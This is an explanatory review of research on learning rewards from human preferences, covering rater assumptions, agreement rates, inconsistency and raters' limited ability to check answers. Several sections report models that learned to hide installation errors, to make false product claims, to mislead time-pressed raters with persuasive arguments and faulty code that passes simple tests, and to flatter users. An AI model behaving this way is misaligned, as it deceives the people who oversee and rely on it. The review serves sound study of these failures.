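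Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analyzed 46 from each group. They used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash preferred caution more 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the safe drive did. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

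The videos changed what people thought of the car, since participants who saw the crash also wrote less favorable comments about its abilities. But seeing a crash may also make people more nervous about traffic in general, which would shift their choices in the same direction whatever they believed about the car. The study can't separate these two effects.

The paper recommends telling raters about known limits of the agent, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle, and showing them its latest behavior at intervals during labeling. It didn't test whether either measure improves the trained agents. Showing the latest behavior may also lead raters to judge with the current agent in mind, when by the paper's own standard they should be thinking of the agent that training will produce.

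### Training on the wrong assumption

If people choose by regret and the training method assumes partial return, the reward model still fits their choices, but it learns numbers close to each action's advantage rather than its reward. An action's advantage is its negative regret, which is 0 for the best action and below 0 for any other. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what happens when an agent is trained on these numbers as if they were rewards.

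Using the exact numbers as the reward doesn't change the best behavior, because an agent that always takes the best action collects 0 and every mistake lowers its total. Training also becomes easier, because the agent learns whether an action was good without waiting for the consequences. This is the safe kind of reward shaping that Ng and colleagues described, with $V^*$ as the potential. In simulations, agents learned faster from these numbers than from the true reward, even when the numbers were estimates. This may explain why the standard method works so well even though its assumption fits people poorly.

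Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether a reward model's estimates are all too high or too low by the same amount. In the task where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, a step forward has an advantage of 0 and a step back has −2, so going forward and back again loses 2 points. If the reward model adds 1.5 to every step, it predicts the same choices, but the steps are now worth 1.5 and −0.5. Each round trip then earns 1 point, and the agent does best by going back and forth forever. If the estimates are too low, the agent is drawn toward anything that ends the task quickly, including bad endings if the error is large enough.

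How often this matters depends on the data. In 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that used the learned numbers as rewards with one that simply took the highest-rated action in each situation. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, which agent did better depended, as the researchers had predicted, on whether the agent could earn points by going in a loop.

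The partial return method failed much more badly on real people's choices in the van experiment. With the first batch of labels, training that assumed partial return always produced a van that did worse than one moving at random, while training that assumed regret always came close to the best result. The two clips in each pair had the same number of moves before the end of a trip, so the labels carried no information about the overall level of reward. To help the partial return method, the researchers then collected pairs in which one clip ended earlier than the other. With the combined data, both methods came close to the best result when they had about 180 choices or more. With 18 to 90 choices, the regret method succeeded more often.

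Making every attempt last equally long, as Christiano and colleagues did, also avoids the problem, because the agent then gains nothing by ending early or late. This doesn't help if the raters' beliefs are wrong. Marklund and Van Roy worked out which combinations of rater and training method lead to the right reward, given unlimited labels and a learning program with an accurate model of the environment.

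| How raters choose | Training assumes partial return | Training assumes regret | Training assumes expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Right | Can be wrong | Right |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Right | Right | Right |
| By regret, with false beliefs | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
| By expected outcome | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Right |

The expected outcome method is the most robust of the three, but it has to learn a second function from the same labels. The bottom row may well describe many real raters. In that case, the standard method wrongly treats whatever they expect to lead to success as valuable in itself, much as the Pong agent learned to value hitting the ball over scoring.

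Confusing reward with advantage has mostly not affected chatbots, because developers usually treat each reply as a complete one-step task. Training then only has to find the best reply to a given prompt, and adding a constant to every reply's score doesn't change which one is best. Knox and colleagues point out that the procedure is the same whether we call the learned score a reward or an advantage. The difference would matter if raters compared parts of longer conversations, where a reply can be valuable because of what it makes possible later.

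## Do paid raters of text reproduce the researchers' ordering?

In studies of language models, the intended objective is usually whatever the researchers mean by a good answer, because nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer that could serve as a hidden reward. To test raters against this objective, researchers label some of the same examples themselves and count how often their labels match the raters', a figure known as researcher-labeler agreement. Researchers also disagree with one another, so their labels are a less consistent standard than a formula would be.

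### Raters who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used human choices to train a language model on tasks that included continuing a story in a "positive and happy" way and summarizing news articles and Reddit posts. Raters from the labeling company Scale AI got a few lines of instructions and some examples that the researchers had labeled, then picked the best of four texts. The instructions for summaries called for accuracy and usefulness and warned against adding information, but didn't mention copying.

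After training on 60,000 labels, the model was what the researchers called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, but they preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the model's summaries.

Copying keeps a summary truthful. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. Raters told to penalize inaccuracy therefore had a reason to favor copies. But the researchers thought this couldn't explain why raters so strongly preferred copies to human-written summaries. They concluded there was a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted and what the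 raters evaluated. Checking whether a sentence is copied takes little time, so raters who mostly did that could work fast.

For two of the tasks, the researchers also labeled a sample of questions that five raters had answered. The table shows how often two people picked the same one of four texts.

| | Positive stories | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
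| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 38% and 46% for researchers and raters, apparently by confusing two rows.

A simple model helps to tell random from systematic error here. Suppose that everyone has the same ordering in mind but follows it on only some of the questions and guesses on the rest. If raters follow it on a share $a$ of questions, researchers on a share $b$, and guessing alone produces a match with probability $c$, then a rater and a researcher match with probability

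$$c + (1-c)\,ab$$

The term $ab$ becomes $a^2$ for two raters and $b^2$ for two researchers. The table then implies that researchers and raters should match on about 47% of the story questions, close to the measured 44%. On summaries they should match on about 52%, but the measured rate is 38% (±5 points). The model is rough because it treats all questions as equally hard. Still, the raters seem to have shared the researchers' idea of a happy story but applied it carelessly, and to have judged summaries by a standard of their own.

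### Training raters to agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to close this gap. They defined the task as producing the best possible short summaries "according to our judgments" and hired labelers because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves.

The researchers compared many summaries and discussed their disagreements with a few labelers before writing instructions. During paid training, new labelers learned which summary the researchers had chosen in some pairs and why. The researchers did not keep labelers who worked too slowly or agreed with them too rarely. The others could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours and sometimes on video calls. Before comparing two summaries, they had to write down what they understood from each without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy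 to miss after reading it.

Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% (± 2 points) of pairs, excluding those on which either side was indifferent. The researchers agreed with one another on 73% (± 4 points), so the difference may be due to chance.

The researchers' agreement with one another limits how often a labeler can match them, but the exact limit depends on why they disagree. If they disagree only on pairs that are toss-ups, a labeler who always picks the summary most of them would pick will match a single researcher 73% of the time. If they instead make random slips equally often on all pairs, the formula above gives 84%. Stiennon and colleagues found that the combined choice of at least three labelers matched a researcher 84% of the time, so pooled labels matched the researchers about as often as any labels could.

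Researchers who had discussed the comparisons with each other agreed on about 95% of them. Much of their disagreement was therefore not a fixed difference in taste, although some may have given in without being persuaded.

The remaining disagreements were often about priorities. In one post, a woman whose mother had left her was afraid of breaking down while shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't quite said. The other was accurate but left out most of her situation. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, but left labelers to learn how to trade them off through practice and feedback.

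The new labelers rated copied summaries of Reddit posts poorly, whereas raters in 2019 had preferred a post's first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time. The comparison isn't exact because Stiennon and colleagues had removed posts with very short summaries, which were usually bad.

On news articles, however, the labelers still preferred the first three sentences, rating them 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.5 for the reference summaries. The researchers found that the labelers had good reasons. In the 20 cases where labelers favored the copied sentences most strongly, 13 of the reference summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. News sites had written these "highlights" for readers who had already seen the headline. At least for news, then, some of the apparent mismatch in 2019 may have come from flaws in the reference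 summaries.

### Screening raters or leaving them alone

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic moved from summaries to assistants that answer all kinds of requests, and they chose their raters in opposite ways.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers on each task. They also had to write good answers to sensitive requests and name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech.

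The contractors who passed the screening test agreed with one another 73% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how often they agreed with the researchers. A second group, hired from the same companies without the test, agreed with one another 77% of the time. The screening therefore didn't produce a more uniform group, although the two groups may have judged different texts.

Screening by agreement is nevertheless common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with other raters and with experts as standard criteria, and notes that agreement can stay low even among people who pass. Stiennon and colleagues left out labels from workers who agreed less often, but their reward model didn't become more accurate. Selecting people who agree with the researchers also can't correct the researchers' mistakes, since it favors people who share them.

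In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn, or the more harmful one when their job was to provoke bad behavior. The researchers chose workers for the quality of their writing, not for agreement. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked dataset.

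Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of some 320 examples, a rate that Bai and colleagues called poor. They suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

The reward model trained on these labels did much better than 63% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic's researchers had put together. It picked the better answer 86% of the time, while people in another group's study averaged 75%. The model could have done this well if many of the crowdworkers' errors were random and canceled out in training. In each of its three most confident mistakes, however, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

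### Why the percentages can't be ranked

| Study | Task | Choice | Raters with researchers | Raters with each other | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Best of four | 38% | 46% | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Better of two | 77% | 69% | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Users' requests | Ranking of four to nine | – | 73% | – |
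| Bai and colleagues | Open conversation | Better of two | 63% | – | – |

Random guessing would score 25% in the 2019 study and 50% in the 2020 study, so their results of 38% and 77% can't be compared directly. Corrected for chance, as in kappa, the raters' agreement with researchers rises from 0.17 to 0.54, while the researchers' agreement with one another barely changes, from 0.48 to 0.46. The same correction turns Bai and colleagues' 63% into 0.26.

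Agreement also depends on how difficult the comparison is. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. This range is wider than the gap between the overall figures of 77% and 63%. Conversations about any topic leave more room for disagreement than summaries of a known text. How far the crowdworkers fell short therefore depends on how often Anthropic's researchers would have agreed with one another on the same conversations.

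How raters express a preference can also change it. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which preferences inferred from ratings often contradicted those inferred from rankings.

### Labels that change when people are asked again

More recently, researchers have tested whether raters agree with themselves. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses. In 200 trials, the researchers secretly swapped the responses and asked participants to justify a choice they hadn't made. Some defended the response they had rejected. Others didn't report the swap but gave reasons that fit their original choice, so they had kept some trace of a real preference.

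The participants matched the labels in Anthropic's published dataset only 56.1% of the time. This figure measures their agreement with the earlier crowdworkers who labeled it, not with researchers. It may understate how well those crowdworkers knew what they wanted, because they had written the requests themselves, while the new participants were reading someone else's conversation.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't record a preference at all. Drawing on decades of research into opinion surveys, they distinguish settled preferences from "constructed" ones, which people put together on the spot from whatever stands out, and from "non-attitudes", which are answers people give only because someone asked. They looked for people who had rated the same or very similar text more than once on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted ratings at least 15 points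 apart as inconsistent.

In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 such pairs were inconsistent. In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the request, the reply and the model were identical. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One of the constructed preferences involved a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person rated 87 and 54. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader is thinking about. These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings, and they depend on the researchers' own reading of each case.

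In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were, including three pairs of requests that had the same meaning in different words. Within these pairs, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to one request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from this dataset, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistencies didn't simply cancel out. Part of this difference may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing raters at random from a small panel would also flip some close votes. The flips show that the verdicts depend on who is on the panel, but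 not that the new verdicts are more accurate. The paper leaves open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

The evidence also comes from ratings, while most RLHF uses comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They also point out that repeated questions can't reveal every problem. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, and both can be consistent.

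A small experiment in Cao, Liu and colleagues' *JudgeProfile* (2026) suggests that people often see the same qualities in a text but weigh them differently. Seven people judged 21 pairs of responses on which AI judges had disagreed. Any two raters agreed on which response was better overall 57.6% of the time, but agreed on which had more of a single quality 92.8% of the time. The overall figure was bound to be low because the researchers had selected disputed pairs.

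If people differ mainly in their priorities, a designer could ask raters about separate qualities and decide how much each one counts. Cao and colleagues tested this on AI judges, but not on human raters. They kept each judge's answers about individual qualities and learned new weights from the labels the judges were supposed to match. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66% to 72%.

### Whose ordering should count?

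Researcher-labeler agreement is the right test only if raters are supposed to stand in for researchers. Stiennon and colleagues explicitly gave them that role. By their standard, a labeler who sincerely preferred a different kind of summary was making an error, which feedback was meant to correct. This makes the objective clear and lets researchers notice when labels drift from it.

The opposing view is that raters should express their own preferences. Bai and colleagues argued that human feedback is most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to express but hard to turn into rules. If researchers teach raters to imitate them, the labels mostly reflect the researchers' intuitions. On this view, labels are good if they reflect what the raters think and the raters resemble the people who will use the system, so 63% agreement with researchers isn't necessarily a failure.

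Neither condition is easy to meet. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the data, a small group to rely on for a collective judgment. OpenAI's contractors were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right that some labels don't express anyone's preference, choosing raters more fairly wouldn't be enough.

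Ouyang and colleagues had a third objective in mind, which was what the user who wrote the request wanted. Labelers had to infer this from the request alone, and the researchers acknowledged that labelers could get it wrong. Agreement with the researchers can't show whether labelers inferred it correctly, because the researchers hadn't written the request either and only the user could confirm what was wanted.

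Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers "really care about". A labeler who followed the training instructions perfectly would therefore sometimes have chosen a response that the researchers considered worse. They did not claim that researchers, labelers or customers were the right source of preferences. They suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, labels from members of that group might deserve more weight. Giving those labels more weight would be a mistake if the aim were to match the researchers or the average rater.

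The two views disagree less about the copied summaries of 2019. Raters who chose copies because they were quick to check were applying neither the researchers' idea of a good summary nor their own.

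## What do raters reward when they cannot check the answer?

Raters thought OpenAI's simulated hand had grasped an object when it had only moved between the object and the camera. They wanted the same thing as the designers and knew what a grasp looks like, but they could not tell from a flat image whether the hand held the object.

Raters also may not know whether a factual answer is right, a program works or software was installed correctly. The evidence can be missing from what they see, as the hand's distance from the object was, or slow to check, like a detail in a long story. Raters can also skip the check and go by something easier to notice, such as a confident tone. These failures often occur together, but they need different remedies, because extra time doesn't help a rater who can't see the evidence, and a search engine doesn't help one who sees no reason to use it.

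### Missing evidence

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches an agent when raters see only part of what happened. In their model, a rater looks at a record of the agent's behavior, such as a log file, and considers what might have produced it. The rater then values the record at the average return of these possibilities, weighted by how likely each one seems:

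$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Here $s$ is what really happened, $O(s)$ is the part the rater sees, $B(s' \mid O(s))$ is the rater's belief that $s'$ happened, and $G$ is the true return. Standard RLHF treats the labels as judgments of $G$, but with enough labels it learns the apparent return $G_{\text{obs}}$ and so trains the agent to look good to the rater.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant installs software while the rater reads the log. The assistant can try the installation normally, try it with error messages switched off, or not try at all. Suppose half of all attempts succeed and the outcomes have the values below. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user doesn't find out about it.

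| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 4 | 4 |
| Failure with errors shown | Error | −2 | −2 |
| Failure with errors hidden | Nothing | −4 | −1 |
| No attempt | Nothing | 0 | −1 |

The rater in this example thinks an empty log has a 25% chance of concealing a failure and otherwise means that the assistant did nothing, so the log's apparent return is 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 0 = −1. An assistant that shows its errors has a true and apparent average return of 1. One that hides them has a true average of 0 but an apparent average of 1.5, so training favors hiding. If the rater put the chance of a concealed failure above 50%, an empty log would look worse than an error message, and training would no longer favor hiding.

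Lang and colleagues call this behavior deceptive inflation. They define the overestimation error of an outcome as the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if the apparent return is not higher. An agent shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return than the agent with the highest true return. In the example, hiding errors raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5.

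Suspicious raters can lead an assistant to spend too much effort justifying its work. Suppose a second program always installs successfully and leaves the log empty, but the assistant can print a long report that the user would rather not see. The installation is worth 4 without the report and 3 with it. A rater who thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt values it at 2, so the assistant gets more credit for printing the report. This is overjustification, in which an agent reduces the rater's underestimation of its work but achieves a lower true return than the best agent. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. If the rater is more than 75% sure that an empty log means success, the assistant can drop the report, but it then gets as much credit for installing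 nothing as for installing the program without a report.

The paper proves that these are the only two ways for the incentive to go wrong, provided that the same events always produce the same record. An agent that looks best but isn't has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than an agent that is best but doesn't look it. Apparent return therefore exceeds true return by more for the first agent than for the second. Because this difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, the first agent must have more overestimation or less underestimation.

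This result is about an idealized rater, and the paper's experiments used simulated raters. In four tests where standard training failed, a training program that knew exactly what the rater believed found the best behavior in three, though the researchers say one of those successes was luck. In the fourth, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so no comparison could show how much the rater minded the messages being off.

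Nobody knows a real rater's beliefs that precisely, so showing raters the missing evidence is more practical. OpenAI did this by adding white lines to the videos of the hand. It reported that the lines solved the problem, but not how much they improved the labels.

### Judging after the outcome

Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet when the rater judges the answer. A customer can rate a shopping assistant right after the conversation but learns only later whether the product was suitable.

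*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) simulated this situation with customers who could not see the features of three products and a chatbot that could. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. For a product with the feature, the score was the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product had the feature scored 0.8.

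When the chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the customers' average score fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models were 8K, though neither was. When the researchers let raters see a simulation of the purchase and its result before rating, satisfaction and the customers' scores rose together. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect for this to work, as long as the chatbot's sales talk can't influence it.

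A language model played the customers and raters during training, so this part of the study doesn't show how people would have rated the conversations. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with people, where the chatbots trained with simulated outcomes did better on both satisfaction and actual benefit. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar gap between satisfaction and honesty. After training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating, but in a shopping test the model made more unverified claims and more often misled customers with literally true statements.

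Delayed ratings suit tasks where the user later sees the result of the answer. A buyer soon notices that a television lacks 8K, but someone given the wrong date for a battle may never find out.

### Three minutes to check a long story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), raters had the evidence but little time to use it. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, saw a story of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests.

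For each task, the raters judged a model's answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they were seeing. RLHF barely changed how often the answers were correct.

| Task | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
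| Reading, with a general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this. Correct judgments earned a bonus, raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

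The programming results show that a model can learn to write faulty programs that pass the few simple tests raters reasonably rely on. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. The trained model wrote programs that were hard to follow, so raters relied on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its code was clear enough for raters to find the mistake.

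When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled raters much less. This suggests that the original training signal caused the problem, but a later study questioned how realistic that signal was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that in the reading task, the reward model judged arguments without seeing the story. The model in training saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases contained too little information to answer the question. Neither model could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the reward model could reward only persuasiveness.

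The original study's first author told them that the story was left out deliberately, because human judges in earlier research hadn't had the full text either. The original paper does leave the story out of its list of training inputs, but doesn't discuss the consequences.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text explains much of the original model's failure to improve, and the older model or its prompts probably explain some of the rest. They did not rerun the programming experiment, where the training code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

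They also did not repeat the human study, but its measurements are still useful evidence about raters. Its raters had the full story, and they still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers when the arguments were persuasive. Three to five readers with no time limit decided which answers were correct, so the errors measure how much more raters miss when they are hurried. More time is the obvious remedy, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so their study can't show how much time would have been enough.

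### Confidence and agreement

Raters may also not check an answer even when they can. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark errors in answers from several language models and told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hidden instructions made some answers sound cautious and others authoritative. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves.

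| Style of the answer | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors, and they found the fewest in the styles where the researchers found the most, which reversed the ranking of the three styles. The researchers checked about 60 answers in each of five styles, 300 in total, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They also knew what they were looking for. But chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 2% and 25%.

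The time needed to check answers probably contributed. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 for examining two answers for seven kinds of error and giving each an overall score. Their median pay was above £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes per pair. That is barely enough time to look up a few claims, and a confident-sounding answer gives raters little reason to check.

First impressions still influenced raters when they were asked about accuracy separately from overall quality. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though an answer to the wrong question can still be true.

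*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which raters were not allowed to check anything. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that agreed with the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. They usually chose the correct explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize.

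The false answers were unusually persuasive. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts per misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The raters weren't the users who held the mistaken belief, so flattery can't explain their choices. The test shows how well people recognize a skillful falsehood on an unfamiliar subject.

The length of a correction may matter too. The preference model used to train Claude 2, which learned partly from human choices, scored the false answer above a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the truth higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. The researchers didn't show people the bare corrections, so we don't know whether human raters would react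 as strongly.

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons in which Anthropic's crowdworkers had picked the answer they found more helpful. A language model compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more polite. Matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted the raters' choice, but raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about six percentage points.

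Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounted for this in examining three datasets, including Anthropic's. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came from cases where agreeing was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data can reward misplaced agreement in particular circumstances but doesn't uniformly teach flattery.

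### Search results, AI verdicts and practice

All these studies used language models that are now old, so the models' error rates are weak evidence about current systems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a more recent Google DeepMind study, tested what helps raters check facts. Participants, who could search the web, judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Measured against labels from high-quality raters, individual participants were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

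On 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority of human raters. The researchers therefore tested whether people could still benefit from its output on these sentences, showing different parts of it to separate groups.

People with no help were right on 69.3% of these sentences. A list of search results with quotations the AI had selected as evidence raised accuracy to 73.3%, and was the only form of help that improved it significantly. The table splits the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right. Neither group saw that verdict.

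| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate where the AI was right, but where it was wrong they did significantly worse than people with no help. The two effects roughly canceled out. Showing the AI's confidence level as well did not prevent this, even though that confidence was low for all these sentences and the instructions warned that the verdict could be mistaken.

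Search results and quotations make checking easier but leave the judgment to the rater. A verdict with a well-written explanation can replace one failure with another, because the writing may sway raters much as an authoritative tone does. The researchers also showed some raters two AI arguments for opposite conclusions, as in a debate. This stopped them from relying too much on the AI, but they were no more accurate than people with no help.

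Jain and colleagues describe earlier results with AI assistance as also mixed. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out mistakes in code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the model alone. Debates helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In those cases a debate can supply the missing evidence, whereas the fact-checking raters could already search for evidence themselves.

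The best results came from using the AI's verdict when it was confident and the majority vote of human raters for the remaining 280 sentences. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters had the search results and quotations.

Assistance stopped helping as raters gained practice. In a later round with people from the same pool, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were alone.

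Some of this improvement may have come from spending more time on each sentence. Raters completed about 25 sentences an hour in the first round and 13 an hour across the groups in the later one. The study did not assign raters to work faster or slower, so the effects of practice and time can't be separated. Still, unaided raters gained more between these two rounds than any form of AI assistance had given them on the hard sentences.

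## How much do instructions change the labels?

Search results and practice help raters who already know what they are looking for. What they look for depends on the task description, its examples and the wording of the question, all of which a designer can easily change. Researchers measure the effect by giving people different instructions for the same kind of items.

### Description, examples and filtering

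Yuan and colleagues ran such a test on the left turn in simulated traffic. They labeled 300 clips themselves and treated those labels as correct. Five crowd annotators then labeled 100 clips each in three conditions. In the first, they saw only the task description. In the second, they also saw five examples that the researchers had labeled and analyzed. In the third, the researchers also discarded labels from anyone who did poorly on a small set of pairs with known answers.

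Agreement with the researchers improved significantly at each step and ended at 98%. The paper shows the first two results only in a chart, without numbers, so it is hard to say how much the examples contributed and how much the filter did.

Filtering out weaker annotators can raise agreement with the researchers without improving anyone's understanding of the task. If half the annotators match the researchers on 98% of pairs and the other half on 80%, overall agreement is 89%, and dropping the weaker half raises it to 98%. Yuan and colleagues also checked labels during the work and rewrote task descriptions where they noticed recurring problems, which does change what raters know.

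The 98% also depends on whose labels count as correct. The researchers wrote the rules and then labeled the clips, presumably by the same rules. The result shows that people with no background in robotics can learn to apply a short ranked list of rules almost exactly as the researchers do, but not whether those rules describe good driving.

### Steering people who know the reward

Instructions can change labels even when raters already know exactly what is valuable. In experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, every participant had learned the full reward of the delivery-van game. The researchers tried to get some participants to choose clips by partial return and others by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best available behavior.

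The researchers first displayed the relevant number next to each clip. Nobody told the participants to use it, but their choices moved close to whichever measure they saw. Computing the number requires the hidden reward, and a designer who could compute that would have little need for raters. The researchers present the method as a proof of concept.

The second method was to train participants to calculate partial return or regret. They studied a worked example, practiced with feedback and then judged 50 pairs. This also worked well, but the question on the screen changed along with the training, so the experiment measures their combined effect.

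The third method changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" One group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points toward partial return, and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points toward regret.

| Method | Target | People (steered, control) | Shift toward the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
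| Showing the number | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
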